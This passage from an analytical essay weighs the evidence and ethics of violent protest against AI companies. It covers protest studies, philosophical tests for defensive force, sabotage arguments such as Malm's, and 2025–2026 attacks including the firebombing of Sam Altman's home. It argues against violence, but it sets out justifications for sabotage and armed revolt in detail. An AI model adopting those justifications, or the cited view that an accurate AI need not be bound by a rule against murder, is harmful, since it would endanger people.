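Better evidence that peaceful protest helps comes from other movements. Dickens, who disclosed that he had donated to PauseAI's American organisation, reviewed five natural experiments in *Do Protests Work?* (2025). One study concerned the Tea Party, a conservative movement that held protests across the United States in April 2009. The Republican vote share at a later election was about 1.5 percentage points lower in counties where it rained on the day of the protests. Rain that day did not predict the 2008 result, which suggests that the rainy counties had not been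 less Republican all along.

Dickens pooled three studies of peaceful protest and found an average gain of about 1.6 points in votes or favourable opinion. When he added an imaginary study with no effect for each real one, to allow for unpublished results, the gain fell to 0.8 points. He left out a study that used rain to estimate the effect of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, because rain before the protests seemed to affect the vote almost as much as rain during them. All the protests he reviewed were large and nationwide, with aims fairly close to accepted opinion, so a small group that wants to ban advanced AI can't assume the same benefit.

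### The Los Angeles riot of 1992

The strongest evidence against a simple backlash comes from Los Angeles. On 29 April 1992, a jury with no black members acquitted four white police officers who had been filmed beating Rodney King, a black motorist. The riot that followed killed 54 people, injured more than 2,300 and destroyed over a billion dollars' worth of property. About a month later, Californians voted in an election scheduled long before the riot.

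Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands, in a study published in 2019, used this timing to examine whether voters became more or less willing to pay for public schools. Rioters and their sympathisers had complained about poor conditions in black neighbourhoods, and the schools nearest the riot had almost no white pupils. Voters had faced separate proposals to fund schools and universities in both June 1990 and June 1992. The researchers took the change in support for schools and subtracted the change in support for universities:

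(schools in 1992 − schools in 1990) − (universities in 1992 − universities in 1990)

The subtraction removes any general change in willingness to spend on education. The remaining change should reflect the riot if nothing else affected schools and universities differently in those two years.

Across 1,676 voting precincts in the Los Angeles basin, support for schools rose by 4.9 percentage points relative to support for universities. The estimated rise was 7.3 points among black voters and 2.8 among white voters. Support generally rose most near the intersection where the riot began. In San Diego, San Francisco and Alameda counties, where people had watched the same events on television, relative support for schools fell by less than one point.

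New voters seem to explain much of the shift. In the week after the riot, 24,587 people in the basin registered to vote, compared with 5,579 in the week before. Officials had extended the registration deadline because of the riot, so some of these people had only been delayed, but the surge was large even for a registration deadline. The new voters were more likely to be black, to live near the riot and to register as Democrats. More than a decade later, they were voting as regularly as people who had registered just before the riot. A survey under way at the time found no change in black residents' views on education spending, which also suggests that the riot brought supporters to the polls more than it changed minds.

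The study's researchers had too few earlier votes to check whether support for schools and universities had previously moved together. They also could not separate the effect of the riot from that of the acquittal, or from that of politicians registering voters afterwards. The change across Los Angeles County was only 0.3 points, so losses elsewhere in the county may have offset a gain in the basin.

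The Los Angeles result doesn't contradict Wasow's, because the two studies measured different things. Wasow estimated how a wave of riots affected white voters' choice of president. Enos and his colleagues measured how a whole local population, including people who identified with the rioters, voted on one policy soon after one riot. A riot can mobilise sympathisers nearby while alienating people further away. Conditions had also changed since the 1960s, when, Enos told the Stanford Social Innovation Review, racial tension in America was near its twentieth-century peak. He warned against drawing direct lessons from the riots of that decade for the present.

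The black community of Los Angeles had a shared identity, a shared grievance and a nearby group of people who had not yet registered to vote. Opponents of AI have no equivalent, so firebombing an executive's house might frighten the neighbours without bringing any new voters to the cause.

### What people say after reading about violence

Experiments give researchers more control than studies of real riots do. Typically, some participants read about a peaceful movement and others read about a violent one with the same aims, and both groups then say how much they support it. *Social movement strategy (nonviolent vs. violent) and the garnering of third-party support* (Orazani, Tabri and colleagues, 2021) combined 16 studies, all but two of them experiments, with 4,598 participants in total. Peaceful movements received more support than violent ones (*d* = 0.25).

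The measure *d* is the difference between two groups' average answers, divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely individual answers vary. It lets researchers combine surveys that use different scales. A *d* of 0.25 is a modest difference. If answers follow the usual bell curve, it means that the average person who read about the peaceful movement was more supportive than about 60 per cent of those who read about the violent one.

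The 0.25 figure compares peaceful protest with violent protest, not with no protest. Some studies also included a group that read about neither tactic. Compared with that group, people who read about peaceful protest were more willing to help by 0.17, a result that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Reading about violence changed willingness by −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. The experiments therefore suggest that a violent movement gives up the sympathy it might have gained by staying peaceful, but they do not show that violence reliably drives people away.

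Results also vary widely around the average. Orazani and colleagues cite one earlier study that found a difference of 0.04 and another that found 0.43. Their meta-analysis found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones, a sign of publication bias (the tendency for striking results to be published more often). According to Dickens, the figures were 0.39 and 0.22, but the gap disappeared after the researchers allowed for differences between the protests.

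Moral objections to violence seem to matter more to people than doubts about whether it works. Dahlum and colleagues, in *Moral Logics of Support for Nonviolent Resistance*, surveyed more than 5,000 people in 33 countries in 2019. Non-violent tactics strongly increased support for a movement, mainly because respondents thought non-violence was right in itself. Arguing that violence works would therefore do little to win these people over.

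Some people are more accepting of violence when peaceful methods have failed. Orazani, Wohl and Leidner's *Third Parties Are Supportive of Social Movement's Use of Violence* reports four experiments with about 460 participants each. In the three about invented movements in Bhutan and Britain, participants were more willing to accept violence when they read that the movement had first tried non-violence without success. This helps explain why radicals so often say they have run out of options, but it doesn't show that a movement would gain support by turning to violence.

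These experiments leave out much of what happens after a real attack. The participants are safe at home, so the results are weak evidence of how they would react if they feared for their own families. Fear could make them demand harsher policing or give in to the attackers. The researchers also decide how to describe the protest, whereas people hear about a real attack from journalists, politicians and friends, who may describe the same event in opposite ways. People who express sympathy in a survey may never act on it by voting, donating or marching.

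### When radicals help moderates

Even if violence makes the people who use it unpopular, it might help others who share their aims. The *radical flank effect* is sociologists' term for the help or harm that a movement's radical wing does to its moderate wing. Chenoweth and Schock (2015) summarise how it could help: moderates may look less threatening beside the radicals, outsiders may give the moderates more support, or the radicals may create a crisis that the authorities resolve by making a deal with the moderates. In the 1960s, for example, donations to moderate civil rights organisations rose as more militant groups became prominent.

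The sociologists Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg have found evidence that violence can both help and harm a cause. In *Does Violent Protest Backfire?* (2018), they asked 800 people to respond to a scenario based on clashes between white nationalists and anti-racist protesters. When the anti-racists used violence, participants thought them less reasonable, identified with them less and supported them less, and support for the white nationalists rose.

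In 2022 the same researchers published two experiments with 2,772 participants about movements that had both a radical and a moderate group. Support for the moderates rose when the radicals used extreme methods, including property destruction and violence, because the moderates seemed less extreme in comparison. Radical demands alone did not have this effect. A violent group can therefore help moderates, at least in an experiment. But the descriptions told participants clearly that the two groups were separate, and after a real attack, opponents of the movement have a strong incentive to treat them as one.

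The best-known evidence from a real protest concerns Just Stop Oil, a British group that campaigned against new oil and gas projects. In November 2022 its members climbed gantries above the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after the protest and published the results in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth. The study had no comparison group of people who had not heard of the protest, so other climate news could have contributed to the small rise.

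Other surveys have looked for damage to the cause itself. Social Change Lab, a British research group, polled three separate samples around a period of disruptive climate protest and found no significant fall in support for climate policies. In *Protest movements*, a member of the group argued that any bias in the samples mattered less because it would be much the same each time. That may be true, but the group still classed the poll among its weakest evidence, and the poll could have missed a small fall in support.

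Just Stop Oil members have damaged property on other occasions, but the M25 protest relied on disruption. It angered many people without attacking anyone, which is why Orazani and colleagues count road-blocking as non-violent in their meta-analysis. Stop AI's blockade of OpenAI's door belongs in the same category. The M25 survey gives some reason to hope that such a protest could help more moderate groups such as PauseAI, but no reason to hope that arson or assault would.

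Outside the laboratory, the evidence on violent flanks is less favourable. Chenoweth and Schock studied 106 mainly non-violent campaigns to change a government or win independence, and found that an armed group fighting for the same cause at the same time did not generally make success more likely. Campaigns with an armed flank tended to attract fewer participants, and smaller campaigns were less likely to win. Most of these campaigns faced undemocratic governments, so the result is only a rough guide to campaigns for new laws in a democracy.

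### The activist's dilemma

A campaign needs both attention and sympathy, but tactics that attract attention can reduce sympathy. Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff named this the *activist's dilemma* in 2020. In six experiments, extreme methods such as blocking highways or vandalising property reduced people's support for the movements that used them. In five of the six, people also became less favourable to the cause itself. Activists still have a reason to use such methods, because a quiet march may get no coverage.

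Wasow found the same trade-off in *The New York Times*'s coverage of black protest. Protester violence was associated with more and longer articles, placed nearer the front page, even after he controlled for police violence. But the extra coverage was more likely to focus on riots than on civil rights. Civil rights leaders partly avoided this trade-off by provoking their opponents into violence while staying peaceful themselves, but the tactic got protesters beaten and killed. It would be harder to use against an AI company, which can call the police to carry the protesters away.

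Protesters sometimes want officials to act whether or not the public approves of the protest. *Race, Violence, and the Effectiveness of Protest* (Druckman, Manekin and colleagues, 2025) found that violent protests brought disapproval but also policy responses, whatever the race of the protesters. Among non-violent protests, only those by black protesters brought a policy response, even though people approved of them less than of those by white protesters. A movement's popularity is therefore an incomplete measure of its success. *The Consequences of Violent and Nonviolent Black Lives Matter Protests* (2024) calls the evidence on whether violence helps or harms a movement inconclusive.

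But the government may not respond as protesters want. A week after King's murder, the Civil Rights Act of 1968 became law. It banned racial discrimination in the sale and rental of housing, a central demand of the movement, but also created new penalties for rioting. Wasow suggests that peaceful and violent protest can both win concessions, but that violence brings a much greater risk of lasting repression.

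### What an attack on AI would probably do

An attack on an AI company or its staff would probably attract far more coverage than a peaceful protest by the same number of people. Much of it would be about the suspect, the victims and security, not about who should control AI. People with no strong view would think worse of the attacker's group, and some might feel more sympathy for the company.

Violence would probably change support for regulating AI less than support for the group that used it. People can condemn arson and still want stricter rules, and surveys about disruptive climate protest did not find that anger at the protesters reduced support for climate policy. Those surveys covered peaceful disruption, so they may understate the damage from an attack on a person. Moderate campaigners would be safest if the public already saw them as separate from the attackers. That separation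 would be difficult for small groups with similar names and a shared history, such as PauseAI and Stop AI.

Officials might respond quickly to violence, but they could do so by protecting AI companies instead of restraining them. *You can't trust violence*, an essay by an AI safety writer, warns that terrorism against supporters of AI would lead to *securitisation*. This means treating a political question as a security threat, which moves decisions from open debate to security agencies. For people who fear that AI will concentrate power, this would be especially bad, because fewer people would have a say in how governments use AI.

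A single attack might have little effect on public opinion. Wasow's results come from a period with more than 750 violent protests, and he accepts that fewer might have had a different effect or none. Repeated attacks would be more likely to make voters see opposition to AI as a threat to public order.

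## Can violence against a dangerous technology be morally justified?

Almost everyone except strict pacifists accepts that people may use force to stop a murderer, whether the intended victim is themselves or a stranger. The best argument for violence against a dangerous technology starts from this permission:

1. People may use necessary and proportionate force to defend others against a grave and unjust threat.
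2. A certain technology poses such a threat.
3. Lawful attempts to stop it have failed.
4. Some force against it is therefore permissible.

The first premise is close to common sense, and anyone who takes the warnings about extinction or tyranny seriously may accept the second. But the conclusion leaves open who or what force may be used against, so the same premises could lead one person to break a machine and another to murder its designer.

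Philosophers have developed several tests for whether defensive force is justified. There must be a *just cause*, meaning a grave wrong to prevent. Anyone harmed must be *liable*, meaning that they have lost their usual right not to be harmed. The force must be *necessary*, meaning that no less harmful method would work, and *proportionate*, meaning that the harm is not excessive for the good it achieves. It must have a reasonable chance of success, and the people using it must have the *authority* to act for those they claim to defend. These tests give very different results for Kaczynski's murders, an act of sabotage that hurts nobody, and an armed revolt after a coup.

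### The people Kaczynski killed

Kaczynski said he was defending human freedom and dignity, which can be a just cause, but his murders were unjustified because his victims were not liable to be killed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes three main theories of what makes a person liable. On the strictest, only someone who is to blame for an unjust threat is liable. The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks moral responsibility for the threat is enough. A careful driver who loses control of her car is not to blame, but she chose a risky activity, so a pedestrian may kill her if he cannot survive any other way. Under Judith Jarvis Thomson's still broader theory, a man trapped at the bottom of a well may kill a woman the wind has blown in above him, because her fall will otherwise violate his right to life.

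None of these theories covers Hugh Scrutton, who ran a computer shop, Thomas Mosser, who worked in public relations, or Gilbert Murray, who opened a parcel meant for his predecessor at a timber lobby. None of the three men was about to hurt anyone. A defender of the murders would have to argue that the men were helping others cause a disaster, and helpers can sometimes be liable. If one woman makes arrows, a second poisons them and a man fires them at a victim, the two women seem as liable as the archer. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a man is drowning someone in a bath, and 110 people each pour in a litre of water for a share in the reward. A hundred litres are enough to kill, so no single helper makes a difference, yet it seems plausible that the victim would be permitted to kill one of them to escape.

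Unlike a shopkeeper who sells computers, those helpers take part in a murder happening in front of them. Several writers, including McMahan, argue that civilians contribute too little to a war to be liable to be killed, even when the war is unjust. A theory broad enough to make Scrutton liable would probably make his customers liable too.

A scientist who builds something while believing it could kill millions is harder to judge. McMahan's comparison with the driver suggests this scientist might bear some liability if the disaster really was coming. Seth Lazar, another philosopher of war, objects that taking a foreseeable risk and having bad luck is too slight a fault to justify killing someone. Even on McMahan's theory, force against a liable person must still be necessary, proportionate and able to avert the threat, and killing one scientist among thousands would do very little to avert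 it.

Killing someone who is not liable can be justified at most as the *lesser evil*, as when a bystander diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. That one person still has a right not to be killed, so the good must far outweigh the harm. Many philosophers also think it is worse to use a person as a means than to harm someone as a side effect. Kaczynski killed three people as a means of publicizing his call for revolution. He had no good reason to think the publicity would save anyone, and he expected the revolution to kill many people. His bombs also injured bystanders, and harm to bystanders counts far more heavily against an act than harm to an attacker.

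Kaczynski also lacked the authority to act for anyone else. Several philosophers think that nobody may use force on behalf of a competent person who refuses the help. Requiring majority consent would be too strict, because if a violent father is beating his five adult children and four of them refuse help, a neighbour may still protect the fifth. Jonathan Parry proposes that a rescuer deciding whether force is justified should not count benefits to people who have refused. Suppose an attacker is about to kill five people in a lift, and the only way to save them will also kill a bystander. If saving five would justify that death but saving four would not, the rescue is wrong if even one of the five refuses. Most of the people Kaczynski claimed to be freeing wanted to keep electricity and modern medicine. On Parry's principle, he could not use the benefits he expected for them to justify his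 violence.

### Have lawful means failed?

It is hard to tell when lawful means have failed, because campaigners can always write another letter or hold another march. The American philosopher John Rawls, whose theory of civil disobedience is the standard one, offered a partial answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, he held that people may reasonably conclude that further lawful efforts would be fruitless if earlier ones have shown the majority to be immovable or apathetic. Rawls was writing about peaceful law-breaking. Violence needs a stricter standard because it does more harm, and because its supporters must first rule out peaceful law-breaking as an alternative.

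Losing a vote is also different from having no vote. If campaigners have made their case and most people still disagree, lawful means have worked as they should, unless the decision violates basic rights or someone deceived the public. Hadshar's example of AI advisers that defend their makers' merger shows how such deception might happen. But people who lose an argument are often too quick to decide that the other side was misled.

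Whether violence is necessary also depends on the chances of success. Suppose a victim has a 90 per cent chance of surviving if he kills his attacker and a 10 per cent chance if he breaks the attacker's arm. Killing then seems necessary. If breaking the arm gave him a 70 per cent chance, killing might not be necessary, even though it would still be safer for him. A peaceful campaign can therefore make violence unnecessary even if it is somewhat less likely to succeed. Research on campaigns against governments gives no good evidence that violence is more likely to succeed.

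Some philosophers would require someone planning an attack to compare it with everything else they could do to protect as many people, not only with other ways of stopping the same machine. Suppose a rescuer has time to save only one of two people, and saving the first requires killing someone while saving the second requires only making a loud noise. The rescuer should arguably save the second.

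People can also be responsible for their own lack of alternatives. A man who destroys his stun gun and then shoots an attacker can hardly say that he had no choice. ETA could not fairly claim that voters had no way to stop the Lemóniz nuclear plant, because the Basque Parliament had approved a referendum on it before ETA murdered the plant's chief engineer. Kaczynski had even less excuse, since he complained that publishers and readers would probably have ignored his argument, not that anyone had banned it.

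### Sabotage that hurts nobody

In a hypothetical case, an activist secretly damages a machine in an empty building, and nobody is injured then or later. A real saboteur could not be sure of this, but the assumption separates harm to property from harm to people. The owner loses money, which courts can order someone to repay. Proportionality is therefore much easier to satisfy than it was for Kaczynski, and the main objections concern democracy and necessity.

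Rawls thought civil disobedience could be justified as a last resort against a serious and long-standing injustice, if it appealed to widely shared principles and groups with similar grievances coordinated their protests. It had to be public and non-violent, and the protesters had to accept their punishment to show respect for the law. He did not say whether non-violence ruled out damage to property. Some later writers allow minor damage that clearly expresses the protesters' message, as when pacifists hammer the nose cones of warheads. Secret sabotage would still fail Rawls's conditions because it is not public.

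The condition about shared principles is especially relevant to protests against technology. Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher with views similar to Rawls's, thought anti-nuclear protesters could not justify breaking the law because they were disputing whether a policy was wise, not whether it violated anyone's basic rights. Robert Goodin replied that nobody can clearly separate the two kinds of dispute. If Dworkin is right, people who fear that AI will cause extinction have a weaker case than people who oppose AI-enabled concentration of power, since they disagree with the government mainly about the size of a risk. Opponents of concentrated power can appeal to equal political liberty, which Rawls put first. But they are usually warning about an injustice that has not happened yet, while Rawls had in mind long-standing ones such as racial segregation.

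Mohandas Gandhi and Martin Luther King would have objected to sabotage for other reasons. The political theorist Karuna Mantena argues that they rejected violence both on principle and because they thought it was futile and would have perverse results. Gandhi expected that if India won independence by force, it would remain the same violent state with different people in charge. On this account, non-violence lets oppressed people recover their self-respect and makes it easier for opponents to live together afterwards. After the Montgomery bus boycott, King concluded that appeals to conscience were not enough without "some form of constructive coercive power". A boycott or an occupation can put heavy pressure on a company without breaking anything.

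Delmas (2018), in *A Duty to Resist*, gives more room to other kinds of law-breaking. She credits the Freedom Riders, who defied segregation on buses in the American South, with helping to persuade the government and part of the public that the system was brutal and unjust. But she also defends some *uncivil disobedience*, meaning principled law-breaking that is secret, evasive, offensive or violent. The usual reasons given for obeying the law are fairness, the duty to support just institutions and the duty to help others in danger. Delmas argues that under serious injustice, these same reasons can require people to resist. As Crooked Timber's *A superb new book on the duty of resistance* (2018) explains, the standard view assumes a society that is already nearly just, and Delmas thinks Rawls was wrong to see his own country that way.

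Her argument does not justify every secret or destructive act, because uncivil disobedience ranges from leaking documents to rioting, and each kind needs its own justification. It does show that secrecy alone doesn't make an act unjustified, since people who hid runaway slaves had to do it secretly.

Andreas Malm, a Swedish scholar of human ecology, makes the best-known recent case for sabotage in *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021). He argues that decades of marches and lobbying by the climate movement had not stopped emissions from rising, and that the movement remembered only the peaceful side of the campaigns for women's votes, for civil rights and against apartheid. Malm accepts that destroying property is violence, but he considers it far less serious than violence against people, which he wants the movement to avoid. He wants activists to target machines that burn fossil fuels, especially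 the luxuries of the rich, to deter investment and push governments to act. He also expects a radical flank to make moderate campaigners look more reasonable.

Critics dispute both Malm's history and his forecast. The movements he cites had peaceful and violent wings working at the same time, so their victories don't show which wing was responsible. The Canadian writer James Wilt, who shares many of Malm's aims, complained that the book neglects the repression that activists would face. Malm's argument is also hard to apply to other technologies. Each machine that stops burning fuel reduces emissions a little, but breaking one machine does little to reduce a danger that remains if any other developer continues.

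Secret sabotage is difficult to justify as prevention because the owner can usually replace the machine, and as protest because anonymous damage is a poor way to communicate with the public. In a working democracy, it would probably also fail the test of necessity. It would still be a much lesser wrong than murder, and many people who condemn Kaczynski could consistently defend it if it delayed a catastrophe that voters no longer had any fair chance to prevent.

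### Armed resistance after a coup

Suppose instead that a small group has used AI to seize the government, cancelled elections, and ordered its forces to shoot protesters. Rawls's conditions no longer apply, since this society is not nearly just and nobody has a duty to respect the new rulers' laws.

The philosopher Jason Brennan thinks people can have a right to resist officials even without a coup. In Reason's *When Nonviolence Isn't Enough*, he rejects the common belief, which he calls the *special immunity thesis*, that force against government agents is much harder to justify than force against civilians. His alternative, the *moral parity thesis*, is that people have the same right of self-defence against both. On his view, a bystander who may stop a stranger from shooting peaceful voters may also stop a soldier from doing it.

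*When All Else Fails*, a review of Brennan's book in The Philosophers' Magazine, suggests that this thesis may be close to a disguised tautology. Whenever someone names a feature that is supposed to protect officials, Brennan can imagine a private person with the same feature. If that person would also be immune, officials have no special status, and if not, the feature is irrelevant. The thesis survives either way, but perhaps only because of how Brennan set up the test. Smith (2019), in *The Ethics of (Un)Civil Resistance*, adds that Brennan never specifies which unjust harms justify defence, so it is unclear whether they include taxation. The thesis also gives no extra permission to attack executives or scientists, because it only lowers officials to the level of civilians, whom the ordinary rules of self-defence still protect.

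Christopher Finlay's theory is more useful for thinking about a coup because it deals with organised fighting. In a review of Finlay's 2015 book *Terrorism and the Right to Resist*, published under the same title, Moore explains that Finlay separates two groups of rights. *Life and Limb Rights* protect people from death, maiming, rape and enslavement, and a victim may kill to defend them. *Political Rights* include free speech and self-government. Killing to defend these is harder to justify because they seem worth less than a life.

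Dictators can exploit this difference by threatening force only against people who won't stay at home and keep quiet. Some philosophers, including David Rodin, think it is wrong to resist with lethal force in such cases. Finlay argues that citizens have every right to keep speaking and assembling. If the government then attacks them for it, it is threatening their lives as well as their liberty, and on his view armed defence can become proportionate.

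Finlay also explains how rebels could gain authority when they cannot hold an election. Mass demonstrations, general strikes and opinion polls can show that a movement has public support, but a lone attacker has no such evidence. Even rebels with authority would be limited in their choice of targets. One form of warfare Finlay discusses allows the assassination of people outside the army who are morally responsible for threats to life and limb, but not of civilians in general. He thinks terrorism could be justified in extremely rare conditions but should always be illegal, because people who consider using it judge their own cause too generously. Moore objects that this would punish people who had acted rightly, and she distrusts a moral theory whose author has to avoid its implications.

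The rebels might face limits on how much they could justifiably harm even soldiers. Many soldiers would be acting under threat, and some philosophers think a person with a partial excuse is liable to less harm. Jonathan Quong disagrees, because a mugger under mild pressure from friends seems no less liable than one acting freely. Destroying an automated weapon would not raise this problem, although rebels facing an army of them might have little chance of success.

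Armed revolt after a coup can therefore pass tests that Kaczynski's bombings could not, but it still might not be the right choice. It would be justified only if strikes and mass refusal were unavailable or clearly inadequate, and a civil war could kill more people than the regime would. Finlay recognises that a movement may ask its members not to defend themselves even when they have a right to, because non-violence offers more hope.

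Changing one fact can alter any of these judgements. If a caretaker is asleep inside the saboteur's building, the sabotage endangers a life. If the coup's leaders agree to free elections, the rebels lose much of their reason to fight. If one of Kaczynski's targets had been about to release a deadly virus, ordinary self-defence would have permitted force to stop the release. These judgements depend much more on who would be harmed, what that person is doing and what other choices remain than on how dangerous a technology is in general.

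### Fanon and Arendt on what violence does to its users

Some defenders of violence value its effect on the people who use it. In *The Wretched of the Earth*, Frantz Fanon, a psychiatrist from Martinique who supported Algerian independence, argued that colonial rule had made its subjects passive and that they could recover their agency by fighting back. Conor McGlynn, writing in Compact after the attacks on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, suggests that this idea might appeal to people who feel powerless over technology.

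The political philosopher Hannah Arendt answered Fanon in *On Violence* (1969). She defined power as people's ability to act together over a long period, and treated violence as its opposite, which people turned to when they lacked power. She thought violence could disrupt things but not build anything lasting, and warned that although it changes the world, "the most probable change is to a more violent world".

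Fanon's argument depends on the colonial setting. His readers lived under governments that had taken their countries by force and gave them little lawful say. A citizen who can vote, speak and organise already has some of the agency that Fanon thought the colonised had lost. A feeling of strength also does not justify harming someone who is not liable. According to Mantena, Fanon and Gandhi disagreed about whether violence would free colonised people, but not about whether they could be justified in using it.

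Arendt made one exception to her rule that violence depends on power. She thought robot soldiers could let one person destroy anyone they liked without the support of others. That would make a regime harder to resist by Arendt's preferred means, but it would not make isolated attacks more effective.

### Why attackers should distrust their own judgement

The tests for defensive force are only useful if people apply them honestly, and someone who already wants to attack may not. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)*, argues that evolution has left people with "corrupted hardware". Our ancestors sincerely believed they were overthrowing corrupt leaders for the good of the tribe, and then took the benefits of power for themselves. If human brains still work this way, the feeling that a harmful act would be righteous is poor evidence that it is. Yudkowsky therefore recommends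 the seemingly contradictory rule "do not murder even for the good of the tribe", because people are so often wrong when they think murder would help the tribe.

Yudkowsky judges acts by their consequences, and he supports a rule against murder, though not an absolute one, because he thinks it produces better results than letting fallible people decide case by case. He would not apply the same rule to an AI that could estimate outcomes accurately and lacked the human tendency to be corrupted by power. He considers it a dodge to refuse to answer the trolley problem on the grounds that no human could ever be certain that a murder would save five lives. People do face terrible choices, he argues, and every legal system accepts some risk of jailing the innocent.

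His evolutionary explanation is speculative, and a person who attacks an executive is more likely to go to prison than to gain power. But self-interest can take other forms, such as fame, relief from helplessness or the revenge that Kaczynski gave in his journal as his motive. People can also take the argument too far. Fear and comfort can bias them towards doing nothing, and a citizen under a murderous regime could use distrust of their own judgement as an excuse to obey. The rule is most convincing when it forbids killing people who are not attacking anyone.

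A group can make serious errors even if all its members are unselfish and reasonably careful. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers situations in which any one of several people can act without the others' agreement. Each tries to judge whether the act would do more good than harm, and may be wrong. If the act would be harmful, the person most likely to go ahead is the one who most overestimates its benefits. The paper calls this the *unilateralist's curse*.

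Suppose that violence would be wrong, that *N* people are considering it, and that each has an independent chance *p* of mistakenly thinking it justified. The chance that any one person avoids the mistake is 1 − *p*. The chance that all of them avoid it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, so the chance that at least one makes it is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

A movement can consist almost entirely of sensible people and still produce an attacker. If 1,000 people each independently have a 1 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that violence is justified, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 99.996 per cent. On average, ten of them would reach the wrong conclusion. If each person's chance of error were one in 10,000, the chance that at least one would be wrong would still be about 9.5 per cent. To bring it down to 1 per cent, each person's chance would have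 to be about one in 100,000.

The calculation assumes that everyone who makes the mistake acts on it, which is too pessimistic, because many people would lose their nerve. It also assumes that their errors are independent, but people in the same movement read the same arguments and talk to each other, so their errors may be linked. Discussion could correct a mistake before anyone acts, or it could spread it to many people.

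Bostrom and his colleagues recommend a *principle of conformity*, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. They could share information, or ask what it would mean if they were the most optimistic person in the group. They could also obey existing laws, or act only if they expect most of the others able to act would approve. The paper's slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought", means that people who obey the law or defer to a majority in this way can keep their own opinions.

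The most serious objection is that some unilateral acts have done great good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues raise this example and accept that conformity might not have improved history overall. But they suggest that people may remember the successes more than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a little extra boldness helped. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses their concession against them. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse does not affect every kind of agent, since people who allow for their own fallibility can largely avoid it.

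These replies offer little support for violence. A leak gives the public information that people can debate and answer, whereas a murder cannot be undone and its victim cannot reply. The curse also applies to the people building a dangerous technology, because one overconfident laboratory may be enough to cause a disaster. This is a reason to hold both the builders and their opponents to laws that neither group writes alone.

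### Is "it would not work" a moral objection?

Opponents of violence often say that it would not work. Some people find this evasive, because it seems to imply that murder would be acceptable if it did work. The answer is indeed incomplete, since anyone who relies on it alone has to reconsider whenever an attack seems to succeed, as at Lemóniz. Killing Hugh Scrutton would have been wrong even if it had stopped the sale of every computer in America, because he had done nothing to lose his right to life.

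But failure also matters morally in itself. Suppose a man has poisoned a woman with a fatal dose, and there is no antidote. McMahan and others think the poisoner is no longer liable to defensive killing, because killing him cannot save her. If they are right, an attack that could not reduce a danger would wrong its victim even if the victim had helped to create that danger. Other philosophers think the poisoner has lost his right to life anyway, and that killing him would be wrong instead because it causes a death without doing any good.

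Violence sometimes seems permissible even when it has no chance of succeeding. If a gang has surrounded a man and is certain to kill him, few people would condemn him for shooting one of its members first. Philosophers have suggested that he is defending his honour, or protesting against what the gang is doing to him. Either explanation could apply to people who fight back against a regime's executioners, but not to someone who attacks a person who is not attacking anybody.

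The hardest question is whether killing an innocent person would be justified if it were certain to prevent human extinction. Those who believe murder is always wrong say no. Many other philosophers would consider it the lesser evil, because extinction would be so much worse than one death. But no real attacker has had that certainty, and Yudkowsky's argument and the unilateralist's curse both give reasons to think that anyone who feels certain is mistaken.

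## Has opposition to AI turned violent, and would violence stop AI?

A very small part of the opposition to AI has turned violent. In the United States, between November 2025 and June 2026, there were an alleged threat against OpenAI's staff, two attacks on homes and an explosion at an electricity substation. Only the alleged threat and the firebombing of Sam Altman's home are clearly connected to fears about AI itself, and the man accused of the firebombing has pleaded not guilty.

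### The record from November 2025 to June 2026

Sam Kirchner co-founded Stop AI, whose members promise to remain non-violent. In November 2025 the group said he had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to its funds. He had reportedly suggested abandoning non-violence during the dispute (Fortune, 2026). A friend remembered him saying it was too late for non-violence, according to Omni's *Motståndet mot AI växer*, a Swedish summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting.

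Kirchner announced on 21 November that he had left Stop AI, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices later that day. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* cites a *Wired* report that OpenAI had warned staff in an internal alert about an activist who had allegedly expressed interest in physically harming employees and might have tried to acquire weapons. No attack followed, and nobody has proved what Kirchner intended. He disappeared, and in July 2026 his friends still did not know what had happened to him.

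On 6 April 2026 someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note with the words "no data centres". Omni describes the attacker as unknown. The note makes the data centre the likely motive, but does not show why the attacker objected to it. Many people oppose data centres because of their effects on the neighbourhood and do not object to AI.

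Four days later, early in the morning, someone threw a firebomb at Altman's home and set fire to a gate. Security staff put out the fire, and nobody was hurt. Less than an hour later, prosecutors say, the same man went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break in and threatened to burn down the building and kill the people inside. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas.

Federal prosecutors allege that he travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026) describes a document police found on him that called for killing AI executives and their investors and asked others to join in. The state charges include two counts of attempted murder, arson of the gate, and attempted arson of an occupied building (San Francisco District Attorney, *Texas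 Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder*, 2026).

The accused man's writings are the best evidence of a motive. Court filings quote him on "impending extinction". The Decoder's *Molotov suspect who attacked Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports that he also complained, in an essay published before the attack, that "a few insecure men at the top" had decided for everyone else that AI should be built. He wrote mainly about extinction, but that complaint is close to the fear of concentrated power.

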